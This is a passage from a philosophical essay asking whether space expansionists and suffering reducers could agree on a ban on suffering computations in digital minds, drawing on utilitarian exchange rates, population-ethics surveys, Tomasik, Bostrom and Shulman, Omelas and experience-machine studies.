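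The argument only requires that the classical utilitarian have some better use for the energy. It doesn't require *H* and *D* to be equal, which several people have doubted. In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson points out that the comparison leaves out the cost and difficulty of making the hardware and software, and that hardware optimised for pain may be cheaper or easier to create. A commenter on Shulman's post thinks pleasure is intrinsically harder to produce, since stimulating a few peripheral nerves is enough to cause horrific pain. These are reasonable doubts about how good the future will be, but they make little difference to the argument. If hedonium were only a tenth as efficient as dolorium, the classical utilitarian would still gain 1.1*ED* by switching.

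The argument is weaker when the suffering is mild. Suppose hedonium yields 1,000 units of happiness per joule and a slightly uncomfortable program yields −1. She gains 1,001 units per joule by replacing the program with hedonium, but only one of these comes from ending the discomfort. She would gain 999 by replacing a slightly happy program that yields 1. Her main objection is therefore to the wasted energy, and she would drop it if the program did work that let her run more hedonium elsewhere. She would then regard its discomfort as compensated suffering, which she regrets but accepts because she thinks the project worthwhile.

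Shulman concludes that the future looks good for hedonistic utilitarians, since it need only contain moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and even quite weak benevolence might bring that about. This offers little comfort to a suffering reducer, because a future with 1,000 units of happiness from hedonium and 500 units of pain from dolorium would count as good on Shulman's test. But a classical utilitarian would much prefer the same future without the pain, even if she were offered nothing in return.

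She may even want a ban for her own protection. Another commenter on Shulman's post argues that hedonium and dolorium will tend to occur in the same futures, because a powerful faction that cares about happiness gives its rivals a reason to threaten to produce dolorium. Classical utilitarians are therefore open to the same extortion as suffering reducers, and have the same reason to want an enforced rule against it. Here too, suffering reducers may be asking for something expansionists already want, though wanting such a rule is not enough for either camp to get it.

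### Does technology separate products from suffering?

People who maximise happiness may own only a small part of the future's computers. Most of the rest could belong to people who want entertainment, profits or scientific results. West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, thinks such people are generally lazy rather than evil, and tolerate suffering only when the easiest way to get what they want involves it. He doubts that the most efficient methods involve suffering. If he is right, people will gradually abandon painful methods out of laziness. He adds that most people will make a small effort to reduce suffering, and that technology will reduce the effort needed.

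West used to expect the opposite, because of factory farming. Americans kill about ten billion land animals for food each year, and technology has made the animals' lives worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outside to prevent vitamin D deficiency, but adding the vitamin to feed let them keep the birds indoors for life. Antibiotics let them pack the birds so tightly that each had less space than a sheet of paper. Someone who prefers to remain anonymous changed West's mind in 2014. He argued that farmers were not trying to hurt chickens, and that once companies can grow meat without a conscious animal, the easiest option will also be the kind one. Trucks have already replaced mules in this way. West also observes that some shoppers pay extra for chocolate made without slavery, while no comparable group pays extra for chocolate made with it.

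If this pattern continued in computers, a ban would mostly prohibit methods that people were about to abandon. But the pattern may be a coincidence. Trucks replaced mules because mules are slow, get tired and need food, and they would have replaced mules that felt nothing just as quickly. The change therefore doesn't show that suffering itself was inefficient. Software has no animal body to improve on, so the history of farms and factories gives us little reason to expect future programs to suffer less. Some users may even need the suffering, as in an experiment on how minds respond to pain.

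West has replied that suffering may be inefficient in software too. Quicksort, a common method of sorting lists, presumably feels nothing, and he expects that a method that suffered while sorting would be slower. He doesn't know whether this holds for more complex programs. He has also become more worried since 2017 that suffering might be useful. He suggests that the most efficient machine for making paperclips may be one that is really sad about the lack of paperclips.

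The quicksort example is weak evidence, because sorting a list doesn't require a mind. The harder cases are programs that must learn, plan or stay motivated, such as the research teams in Tomasik's string theory example. If they work equally well on bliss or agony, laziness doesn't favour either design, and a developer who doesn't care might choose agony by accident. The argument then depends on West's further claim that people will make a small effort to prevent suffering. That claim is plausible when the two designs work equally well and everyone knows which one involves suffering.

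Commenters on West's essay raise other difficulties. One suggests that somebody who wants to play a historical or fantasy character in a realistic game might find it easiest to fill the game with conscious characters. Even if very few people did this, they could create an astronomical amount of suffering with the computing power available in space. Another commenter cites religious torture as evidence that people have often been sadistic for no practical purpose. West thinks a desire for power explains such cases better. He may be right, but a torturer who wants power still has a use for suffering, and better technology wouldn't necessarily give him a substitute.

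A third commenter thinks West has the order of events backwards. They believe people developed cultured meat because they were already concerned about animals, and that the abolition of slavery owed more to changing moral views than to industrial machines. On this account, suffering will still decline, but only because people object to it and look for alternatives. A suffering reducer could then reasonably see a ban as part of what causes the decline, rather than as a formality at the end of it.

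West's solution is also less complete for expansionists than for the rest of us. A farmer can replace a mule with a machine that feels nothing, and we could do the same everywhere if we only wanted products. But an expansionist wants to fill space with conscious minds, so she has to make them happy. That is harder than building machines that feel nothing, though she has every reason to try.

### Restrictions that expansionists have already proposed

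Bostrom and Shulman have written about how valuable a large future could be, and they have also proposed, very tentatively, much of what a ban would contain. They suggest that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. A happy digital actor could still play a character in pain, as human actors do, as long as the performance didn't create a separate character inside the actor's mind who really suffered. They also suggest that governments should regulate the reproduction of AIs, because companies and states that create minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathy for them and may create minds whose lives are not good enough.

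Bostrom and Shulman are willing to enforce such rules inside privately owned computers. Otherwise someone could secretly create, imprison and torture minds, so they suggest something like child protective services. The inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime it finds and then erases its memory of everything else. This should encourage anyone who doubts that expansionists would accept an enforceable ban, because Bostrom and Shulman suggest it without asking suffering reducers for anything in return.

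However, they don't propose a complete ban. They think some limited harms to digital minds might be justified where it would be permissible to treat humans or animals similarly. They expect fewer such exceptions for digital minds, because it may be more feasible to design a digital mind that achieves important goals without suffering. *The Interests of Digital Minds* similarly suggests that experiments on some digital creatures should perhaps follow rules like those for animal research, where scientists are supposed to replace animals where possible, use fewer of them, and reduce their pain. A suffering reducer who obtained a complete ban would therefore also end the experiments that these proposals permit.

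If avoiding this remaining suffering takes few resources, expansionists could give up the exceptions too. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if humans kept 0.01% of all resources and the rest went to digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into well-being, a total utilitarian would consider the outcome about 99.99% as good as giving those minds everything. Similarly, if inspections and painless replacements used 0.01% of a galaxy's resources, she would lose about 0.01% of the value she hoped for, before counting the suffering that the ban prevented. Even a slight dislike of that suffering would be enough for her to accept the ban without compensation.

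Expansionists may not control the future. Tomasik thinks competition could favour agents that care only about spreading, or that people could build an AI whose goals nobody shares. In such a future, the fact that today's expansionists dislike suffering would matter very little. A promise from them to ban it would matter just as little, unless it had led them to build institutions that could survive the loss of control. A suffering reducer worried about this should ask for help building those institutions now, since a promise about how expansionists will use their own computers doesn't address it.

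### What surveys show about ordinary opinion

Bostrom, Shulman and West hold unusual views. Baumann says that effective altruists who focus on the long-term future can largely agree that the well-being of all sentient beings matters, possibly including nonbiological ones, but that this outlook is uncommon in wider society. If settlers resemble the general public, the public's views matter.

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people to take an open online survey that accompanied Tegmark's book on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, published it. Comparing the same people's answers to two of the questions, "What should a future civilization strive for?" and "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?", would show whether those who favour expansion have different goals from those who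 don't. The sample is large, but people who seek out a survey about superintelligence probably differ from people who don't. Respondents could also name a goal without saying what they would sacrifice for it.

In one experiment in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), 474 Americans imagined a world containing both extreme happiness, "similar to the feeling of falling in love", and extreme unhappiness, "similar to the feeling of being tortured". Some were told that each person was either happy or unhappy, and others that everyone alternated between the two states. Participants then said what percentage of happiness would make it better for the world to exist than not. The average answer was about 75% in both versions, or roughly three times as much happiness as suffering.

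This could mean that people give suffering more weight than happiness. But Caviola and colleagues point out that they may instead have thought torture is more intense than falling in love, in which case a classical utilitarian could give the same answer. The researchers tried to remove this ambiguity in a second experiment by using a scale from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the greatest bliss. They told 356 participants that the happy people were either mildly or extremely happy, and the unhappy people either mildly or extremely unhappy. The table compares the participants' average answers with those of someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, taking "mild" to mean 1 point and "extreme" to mean 100.

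| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share of happy people required, on average | Share required with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |

Participants required more happy than unhappy people in every case. But when the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, they required fewer happy people than a classical utilitarian would. They noticed the intensity of the experiences but adjusted their answers far too little for it, so we should not read 72% as a precise exchange rate.

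The answers also show how much suffering people will accept in a world. Someone who requires 75% happy people thinks a world is better than no world even if a quarter of its inhabitants feel as though they are being tortured. She may still want to help those people, since the question only let her choose between the whole world and nothing. A ban on gratuitous suffering would let her keep the happy people and help the rest.

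People seem much less willing to cause suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and other people similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it to give ten people a minute of pleasure each, and all but one said they would refuse no matter how many people benefited. Such a small study is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that most people would hesitate to run a suffering computation even for a benefit.

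In some experiments, however, Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred to add new suffering people to an already miserable world, as long as this raised average welfare. Both suffering reducers and classical utilitarians would object, since the additions increase total suffering and help nobody. So people don't reliably condemn pointless suffering when a question draws their attention to an average, although participants' preference for the population with the better total grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

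In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering interprets the experiments as showing that people give misery somewhat more weight than equally intense happiness. On that interpretation, the public already leans slightly towards a suffering-focused view. A related finding is that people think adding a happy person is as good as adding an equally unhappy person is bad. Stijn Bruers, in an evaluation for the Unjournal, has weak confidence in this finding because he expects the answers to depend on which populations people can choose between.

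These surveys make it plausible that most people dislike suffering, including suffering in people who don't yet exist. They don't show whether people would extend this concern to software or act on it when it became expensive, and they provide little evidence about expansionists in particular. In a more useful survey, researchers would ask people who want to settle space to choose between two programs that do the same job, one that suffers and one that doesn't but costs 1% more to run. Those who chose the painless program without being offered anything in return would not be conceding anything by accepting a ban at that price. The researchers could then raise the extra cost to 10% or 50% and see who changed their minds.

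## The case that a ban would still cost expansionists something

Someone who would pay 1% more for a painless program might refuse to pay 50% more, not because she has changed her mind about suffering but because she thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. Two people can agree that a computation contains suffering, and that this is bad, yet disagree about whether to run it. If expansionists and suffering reducers disagree in this way, a ban would stop expansionists from running computations that they think make the world better.

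Expansionists would give something up under a ban only if some useful computations suffer and their painless substitutes work less well. Nobody knows how common such cases will be, but we will assume there are some.

### Weighing a benefit against suffering

Let *s* be the suffering in a computation. Let *b* be the computation's advantage over the best substitute without suffering, not counting *s*. For instance, a painful algorithm might use less energy than any painless one, and an expansionist might use the energy saved to run happy minds. If those minds would enjoy 40 units of happiness, *b* is 40.

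A classical utilitarian gives equal weight to a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering, so she runs the computation when *b* > *s* and regards its suffering as compensated. When *b* < *s*, she prefers the substitute and regards the computation's suffering as gratuitous.

A weak negative utilitarian has an exchange rate, *w*, which is greater than 1. She needs *w* units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering, so she objects when *ws* > *b*. The two therefore disagree when

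*s* < *b* < *ws*.

Suppose *s* and *w* are both 10. The table shows how much better or worse each party thinks the world would be if somebody ran the computation instead of its substitute.

| Advantage (*b*) | Classical utilitarian (*b* − *s*) | Weak negative utilitarian (*b* − *ws*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −95 |
| 40 | +30 | −60 |
| 200 | +190 | +100 |

At *b* = 5 both utilitarians reject the computation, so the classical utilitarian concedes nothing by promising not to run it. At *b* = 40 a ban is a loss of 30 units of happiness by her count and a gain of 60 by the weak negative utilitarian's, which leaves room for a trade. She would accept the ban in return for anything that created more than 30 units of happiness elsewhere, and the weak negative utilitarian would give up to 60 units to get it.

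At *b* = 200 both want the computation to run, and a ban would leave both worse off. Only a strong negative utilitarian, who gives happiness no weight, still objects to running it. *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls her view "trivially false" because preventing a pinprick is less valuable than creating a googolplex of units of well-being. An expansionist who agrees will think that a ban at *b* = 200 loses something very valuable, however much she dislikes the suffering.

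Even a strong negative utilitarian should allow some suffering computations, because a painful program might prevent more pain elsewhere. In *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, Tomasik thinks it wrong to give Bob a mild one-minute headache so that Alice can have an extra ice-cream cone she doesn't crave, but not wrong to do so to spare Alice a two-minute headache. Similarly, a medical simulation might contain 10 units of suffering and lead to a treatment that prevents 50. A ban with no exceptions would forbid the simulation and leave 40 more units of suffering in the world.

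### How high is the exchange rate?

The range in which the two sides disagree depends heavily on the exchange rate, *w*. When *s* is 10, someone with a *w* of 1.5 disagrees with a classical utilitarian only about computations with an advantage between 10 and 15. The range is 10 to 100 when *w* is 10, and 10 to 10,000 when *w* is 1,000.

In *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, Contestabile (2022) uses experiments by Caviola and colleagues to estimate the public's exchange rate between happiness and suffering at about 3 when both are extreme and about 1.5 when both are mild. Even rates this low can change whether happiness outweighs suffering overall. In polls across more than 150 countries between 2005 and 2011, people rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible), and the average was 5.3. If 5 is neutral, the average is slightly positive, but when Contestabile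 doubles the weight of the answers below 5, the total becomes negative. This is a debatable way to measure suffering, since someone who rates her life a 4 may be disappointed with it without suffering much.

At *b* = 40, a person with an exchange rate of 3 would side with the expansionist, because the benefit is four times the suffering. So even if most people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, many might oppose a ban on useful computations.

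How much happiness Tomasik would require to justify suffering depends on how bad the suffering is. He thinks it would be worth one person's stubbing a toe, with 15 seconds of pain and no lasting injury, for two others to have an extra week of a joyful honeymoon. Because a real honeymoon also relieves stress, which would bias the comparison, he then imagines a machine that creates the happy couple for a week, after which they vanish. He still thinks this is worth a stubbed toe, though he doesn't feel strongly about it. For mild feelings in general, he might say that about 100 people's pleasure can outweigh one person's pain. But he isn't sure that any amount of happiness could outweigh one minute of burning alive, and if it could, he thinks it would take billions of years of happiness (one billion years is about 5 × 10¹⁴ minutes). So Tomasik might let a mildly uncomfortable program run for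 a modest benefit but refuse to run an agonising one for almost any benefit.

Using an exchange rate also requires people to measure happiness and suffering on one scale before they decide how much each matters. Knutsson doubts that they can, because a person's estimate of how much someone suffers may already reflect her values. For example, a suffering reducer might say that the computation contains 100 units of suffering and that the classical utilitarian underestimates how bad it is, rather than agree that it contains 10 units and give each one ten times the usual weight.

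The two would still disagree at *b* = 40, but an agreement between them would be harder to write. Both could sign a rule against any computation whose suffering exceeds its benefits, then find they disagree about which computations it forbids.

### The robotics company

Tomasik compares the dispute over the robotics company's painful algorithm to current disputes over animal testing. He thinks a similar compromise could govern psychological experiments on conscious artificial minds. The ethics committee in effect sets a minimum value of *b* when it decides whether the company needs the algorithm.

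Suppose the company has 100 uses for the algorithm, each of which would cause 10 units of suffering. In 50 of them the advantage over a painless algorithm is 5, in 40 it is 40, and in the last 10 it is 200. A company that ignored suffering would go ahead with all 100 and cause 1,000 units. A classical utilitarian running the company would voluntarily drop the first 50, which leaves 500 units. A committee that required an advantage of more than 100 would allow only the last 10, which leaves 100 units.

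The committee is therefore asking the classical utilitarian for a real concession. She would give up 40 uses that she thinks worthwhile, losing 30 units on each, or 1,200 in total. A weak negative utilitarian with an exchange rate of 10 would gain 60 units from each use given up, or 2,400 in total.

Deciding alone, the classical utilitarian would require an advantage of more than 10, and the weak negative utilitarian would require more than 100. Tomasik expects a compromise between camps to reflect each side's chance of winning if they fought for complete control, so the committee's minimum would probably fall in between. A minimum of 30 would allow the 40 middling uses and give the suffering-focused side only what a classical utilitarian would have done anyway, whereas a minimum of 50 would forbid all 40.

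The company also knows far more about its algorithm than the committee does, and it profits if the committee overestimates *b*. It could present a use with an advantage of 40 as having an advantage of 200. It might also look less hard for painless substitutes, since finding a good one would lower *b* and end its exemption. A complete ban would make the company look for substitutes, but it would also forbid the 10 uses that the weak negative utilitarian thinks are worth the suffering.

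### Suffering as pollution

Tomasik also compares suffering subroutines to pollution. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river saves money while the people downstream bear the harm, which economists call an externality. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the people downstream could pay the owner to stop, and both would gain if the harm to them was greater than the cost to him. Negative utilitarians could bargain with other factions over painful algorithms in the same way.

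At *b* = 40, a classical utilitarian would accept any compensation worth more than 30 units and a weak negative utilitarian would offer up to 60, so they have room to bargain. At *b* = 200, the weak negative utilitarian wouldn't offer anything.

Negative utilitarians could give away many of the stars and planets they might otherwise control, because they would want some computing power to study how to reduce suffering but don't want to fill the universe with anything. However, an expansionist might use the stars she gained to run painful algorithms, so negative utilitarians would need the agreement to cover those stars as well as the ones she already had.

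Krauss, in a law journal, proposes a related "moral market", in which people pay others to stop doing things the buyers think immoral and the sellers don't mind either way. A seller who didn't mind suffering would want at least 40 units to give up the computation with an advantage of 40, while the classical utilitarian would accept a little over 30.

The comparison with pollution is imperfect, because people downstream can bargain for themselves and keep the money if they decide to put up with the waste. The suffering subroutine has no part in the bargain and gets nothing if the bargain fails. Someone who believes that minds have a right not to suffer for others' benefit may feel that the builder should stop without being paid. Tomasik observes that offering people money to compromise on something they hold sacred seems to make them less willing to do so. They are more open to trading one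 sacred value for another. An expansionist who regards a large future as sacred might therefore refuse a ban in return for extra planets, but accept it in return for an end to the campaign against settlement.

### Omelas and the share of suffering

In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), the citizens of a beautiful city all know that their happiness, friendships, health and even good weather depend on the misery of one child, whom they keep alone in a dark room. Tomasik, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, points out that they don't wish the child to suffer. They just can't have their paradise without it. They would presumably be glad to have an equally good city without the child's misery, but if such misery were banned, they would lose the city.

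When Tomasik first read the story in 2006, he thought that people who worried too much about the child were ignoring the scale of the joy elsewhere. Many expansionists would respond the same way, but Tomasik now leans towards negative utilitarianism. Other readers object that the arrangement is unfair, but would accept it if everyone had to suffer a little for their own greater joy. No exchange rate between suffering and joy can account for this objection, because it concerns who suffers as well as how much.

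Theologians have had a similar argument about God. Process theologians believe in a God of limited power who pushes the world towards greater good but can't prevent all the evil that comes with it. David Ray Griffin, one of them, thinks the good outweighs the evil and makes it worthwhile. John Hick replies that we can hardly expect the starving, or the victims of Auschwitz, to see it that way. Hick's reply also applies to compensated suffering in computers, because the benefit usually goes to someone other than the mind that suffers. A classical utilitarian can accept this and still think the world is better with both the suffering and the benefit than with neither.

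Suppose Omelas has 100,000 inhabitants, and the child's misery is as intense as each citizen's joy. A weak negative utilitarian would have to weigh suffering about 100,000 times as heavily as happiness to think the city worse than nothing. Tomasik expects a far higher share of suffering if we settle space. In his essay on superhappiness, he finds it plausible that settlement would produce 10 times as much happiness as suffering, or perhaps 100 times. At 100 to 1, a city of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 people as miserable as the child, and at 10 to 1 it would contain about 9,000.

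The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) uses a much lower figure, assuming that only one part in 100,000 of all future experience is negative. This is meant as a conservative assumption, not a best guess. Combined with Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁴⁸ years of human experience, it implies 10⁴³ years of suffering. Both this ratio and Tomasik's are guesses, since nobody has data on settled galaxies.

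A weak negative utilitarian thinks a future is better than nothing only if its ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than her exchange rate, which is the number of units of happiness she needs to offset one unit of suffering. If a future has 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, a classical utilitarian values it at 900. A weak negative utilitarian with an exchange rate of 10 values it at zero, so she doesn't care whether it happens. If a ban halved the suffering, but the painless substitutes were less efficient and reduced happiness by 100 units, the classical utilitarian would value the new future at 850, a loss of less than 6%. The weak negative utilitarian would value it at 900 − 500 = 400, so she would now have a good reason to support settlement.

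Somebody with an exchange rate of 1,000 would still prefer that the settlers stayed home. But a ban would roughly halve what she sees as the harm of settlement, so she might support the ban even more strongly.

The example probably overstates what a ban could do, because Tomasik's ratios average over many possible futures, including some in which nobody who agreed to a ban is still in control.

Some expansionists would also object strongly to a small share of suffering. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes views on which good things add less and less value as they accumulate, up to a ceiling, while bad things count separately. Suppose one star system full of flourishing people gets us halfway to the ceiling. Once a civilisation has filled 20 billion galaxies, another such star system adds almost nothing. But using one star system's worth of resources for suffering would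 remove as much value as the first flourishing star system added.

An expansionist with this kind of view would gain very little from more computation once the civilisation was large, so *b* would be close to zero for her and she would want a strict ban for her own sake. If she instead thought that value kept rising in proportion to resources, as a classical utilitarian does, one star system's worth of suffering among 20 billion galaxies would hardly matter compared with the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most views with a ceiling behave like this proportional view in practice, because the universe is so large that nothing we do could bring its value noticeably closer to the ceiling.

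### Bans with and without exceptions

If a classical utilitarian judged which suffering was gratuitous, a rule against only gratuitous suffering would forbid the 50 uses of the robot algorithm with an advantage of 5. She would lose 5 by replacing each one but gain 10 by ending the suffering. The table compares this rule with the committee and a complete ban, starting from what she would do without restrictions.

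| Rule | Suffering left | Cost to a classical utilitarian | Gain to a weak negative utilitarian (*w* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gratuitous suffering only | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Committee that requires *b* above 100 | 100 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Complete ban | 0 | 3,100 | 1,400 |

The classical utilitarian gives up the most under the complete ban, but it is not the best rule for the weak negative utilitarian. She loses 1,000 units when it stops the last 10 uses, which she thought were worth their suffering. The classical utilitarian would also lose more from the ban than she would be willing to give up for it, so the two could agree on the committee but not on the ban. A strong negative utilitarian would rank the rules by how much suffering remains and prefer the complete ban. Suffering reducers may therefore need to settle their own disagreement before deciding what to ask for.

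The narrow rule adds nothing in the table only because a classical utilitarian would follow it anyway. If people who ignored suffering ran the company, the rule would stop 50 uses they would otherwise go ahead with. The weak negative utilitarian would gain 95 units from each use stopped, or 4,750 in all, almost twice what she could then gain by replacing the narrow rule with the committee.

A ban on all suffering might require expansionists to give up far more than the table suggests. If even very simple processes can suffer, there would be no painless substitute, and *b* would be the whole value of the digital civilisation. However, Tomasik writes on Essays on Reducing Suffering that some computer and program designs probably involve less of this suffering than others. Expansionists could agree to use those designs and give up much less, but some suffering would remain.

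A partial ban can also start with the suffering that takes the least sacrifice to prevent. Tomasik illustrates this with two groups competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if this means removing most wild habitats. If each group has an even chance of winning everything, each can expect 50% of what it wants. The welfarists could instead propose to remove 60% of the suffering animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They could also provide lifelike robot animals that don't feel it when a predator eats them, or simulated wildlife without the computations for suffering. Tomasik thinks this might give each side about 60% of what it wants.

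But not every ecologist would accept the robots. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that he was glad to know there were predators in his woods, even if he never saw them, and that he would be less satisfied with "robot beasties". A perfect imitation would look the same to him, but he would still think he had lost something.

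## Views on which a good life or world must be realistic

Dennett would miss the real predators in his woods even if he could never tell they were gone. Other people feel the same way about human lives, and suspect that a future without suffering would be fake. They may want contact with reality, meaning that nobody is deceived about her situation. They may want real stakes, meaning effort, risk and the possibility of failure. Or, like Dennett, they may want authentic nature, including predation. A person can hold any of these views without the others, and they require very different amounts of suffering.

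### Contact with reality

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved. In the version quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, you would enter it for the rest of your life and forget you had entered. Everyone else could have a machine too, so you wouldn't need to stay out to help them. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers have concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel.

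A ban on suffering computations would not require anyone to fill galaxies with contented people whose lives are illusions, a future that an expansionist who agrees with Nozick would not want. Suffering doesn't put people in touch with reality, since a lifetime of agony in an experience machine would bring someone no closer to it. And a digital woman who knows that she is a program, whose friends have minds of their own and whose work solves real problems, is not deceived, however pleasant her life is.

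Truth and painlessness conflict when the truth hurts. Suppose this woman's friend dies. If engineers spare her grief by hiding the death, they deceive her. They could instead tell her and alter her so that she feels fine, but many people would find that disturbing too. Hindriks and Douven tested a similar case, replacing Nozick's machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive. The share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Nearly half still refused, and some of them may have thought that feelings should fit the facts. Anyone who thinks so has a reason to keep grief, at least in a world where friends still die.

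People also seem to care less about reality than Nozick supposed. When Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, 66 preferred reality, but about a third of those 66 gave reasons that ignored the instructions, such as a worry that the machine might break down (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). Others may have shown status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In one well-known demonstration of this bias, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and offered to swap it for the other, and only about 10% accepted (described in Weijers, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, 2013).

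In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked three groups of 24 undergraduates to imagine that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and that they could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% wanted to unplug when told nothing about their real life, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they know, even if it is virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine.

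The prison version is the most relevant to a ban, because in it contact with reality would have meant a great deal of suffering. All but three of the 24 students chose to stay plugged in. However, the groups were small, and the philosopher Basil Smith objected that unplugging would also have meant losing everyone they knew.

Weijers later studied how much these relationships matter. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), he asked 140 Americans about a machine that serves one person, and 58% said it would be best for them to stay out. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so they would have no contact either way. Only 32% of this group said they should stay out. Much of what people want from reality seems to be relationships with other people. A ban on suffering computations would still allow these, because a digital person's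 friends must have real minds but don't have to suffer.

People probably prefer reality when it doesn't require giving up any pleasure. More than 90% of the participants in a study by Rowland thought that a stranger should choose a real life over an equally pleasant one in a machine, though Rowland didn't let them answer that the two were equally good. An expansionist can therefore insist on truthful lives and accept a ban while losing almost nothing. She would lose only feelings such as grief, which she might think a truthful life should include.

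### Real stakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, worries that a painless life would lack something else. In his essay *Serious Stories* (2009), on the website Read the Sequences, he observes that writing manuals tell novelists to make their characters suffer, and that a story in which everything goes right is excruciating to read. He wonders whether such a life would also be excruciating to live. The essay belongs to what he calls fun theory, an attempt to describe a very good future that people would want to live in. *Fun Theory*, an introduction to the subject, explains that such a future would need challenge and learning as well as pleasure and love.

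One answer he considers is that a good story needs striving but not pain. This seems right about much of ordinary life. A chess player can concentrate for hours, lose, and feel only mild annoyance. Building a bridge involves striving only if the bridge could fall down, but nobody has to get hurt if it does.

With or without a ban, the demand for real stakes would be harder to meet in the "solved world" that Nick Bostrom imagines in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where technology is so advanced that nobody needs to make an effort for anything. People there could still give themselves artificial purposes, as they do in games. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, although she could easily carry it there. But if rescue is always available, people can be in serious danger only if somebody withholds it. An expansionist who wants dangerous lives in such a world would have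 to arrange the danger deliberately, and it isn't obvious that the stakes would then be more real than those in a game of golf.

A commenter on *Serious Stories* argues that real accomplishment requires real obstacles, which require real consequences, which require pain. The last step is doubtful, because a scientist whose theory turns out to be false after ten years of work has lost something important even if she takes the news calmly. But if she feels nothing at all, we may wonder whether she ever cared about the theory. Caring about something seems to involve being disposed to mind when it goes badly, and this is the best reason to think that stakes require some suffering. That reason applies to disappointment and perhaps heartbreak, but not to torture.

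The philosopher Michael Brady defends suffering on other grounds. In *Suffering and Virtue* (2018), he argues that we need it to develop virtues, and need those virtues to flourish. This is plausible for humans, since few people become brave or patient without something to endure. An engineer who designs a mind could perhaps make it patient from the start, though Brady's supporters might reply that a virtue nobody has earned or used is worth less. Compassion is a more awkward case, because a person can exercise it only if someone else suffers. Engineers who created sufferers so that others could be kind to them would be treating those sufferers much as the citizens of Omelas treat the child.

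Yudkowsky is drawn to what he calls the path of courage. He would remove the pain that destroys people, such as torture, starvation and endless drudgery, and make people strong enough to bear the rest. People would still have broken legs and broken hearts. He prefers this to the complete abolition of suffering that David Pearce proposes, but admits that he may simply be afraid of a world so different from ours.

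A commenter called Pablo tests this preference with a reversal much like De Brigard's, asking whether a child who grows up in a world that has never contained pain should introduce the kind that Yudkowsky wants to keep. Most of us would find it hard to recommend that she introduce heartbreak, which suggests that some of our attachment to it is status quo bias. But the test is inconclusive, because the child may not know what she is missing, just as a person who has never been in love may not see the point of it.

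Yudkowsky could sign a ban on only severe suffering without giving up anything he wants, but a ban on all suffering would rule out broken hearts, which he wants to keep.

### Could a signal replace pain?

He might give them up more readily if something else could protect us as pain does. Pain stops us from leaving a hand in a fire, and Yudkowsky guesses that engineers could replace it with an urge to avoid harm that didn't feel intolerable.

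Some people already feel pain without minding it. In a condition called pain asymbolia, which results from damage to brain areas that process emotion, they can describe where a pain is and how strong it is, but it doesn't bother them. This can be dangerous. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay mentions a girl with the condition who is now mostly blind because of injuries she gave herself. She had the information that pain carries, but not enough motivation to act on it.

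Her case shows that removing the distress is dangerous if nothing replaces it, but a designer could replace it. Yudkowsky points out that adding the same amount to the value of every outcome doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility, one that always picks the option with the highest value on average. Suppose such an agent assigns −50 to touching a hot stove and 0 to leaving it alone. If we add 1,000 to both, the values become 950 and 1,000, and the agent still leaves the stove alone. Human brains don't work like this, because they have separate circuits for reward and punishment. Yudkowsky adds that he has never heard of people born without pain finding a shortage of pleasure intolerable, so removing pain probably doesn't turn mild pleasure into a new kind of pain.

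We can't tell how a program feels from the numbers in it. A company could add 1,000 to every value in its robots' software and claim that they are now happy, without changing their experience. If suffering comes from getting less than expected, a robot that expects 1,000 and gets 950 might suffer just as much as when it expected 0 and got -50. Inspectors enforcing a ban would need a better way to identify suffering than checking whether a number is negative.

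Another commenter thinks the worst thing about pain is that you can't ignore it. People can learn to sleep in a ship's engine room, but not with a stubbed toe. A substitute for pain must also be hard to ignore, or people will walk on broken ankles. If being impossible to ignore makes a signal unpleasant, a little distress may be unavoidable.

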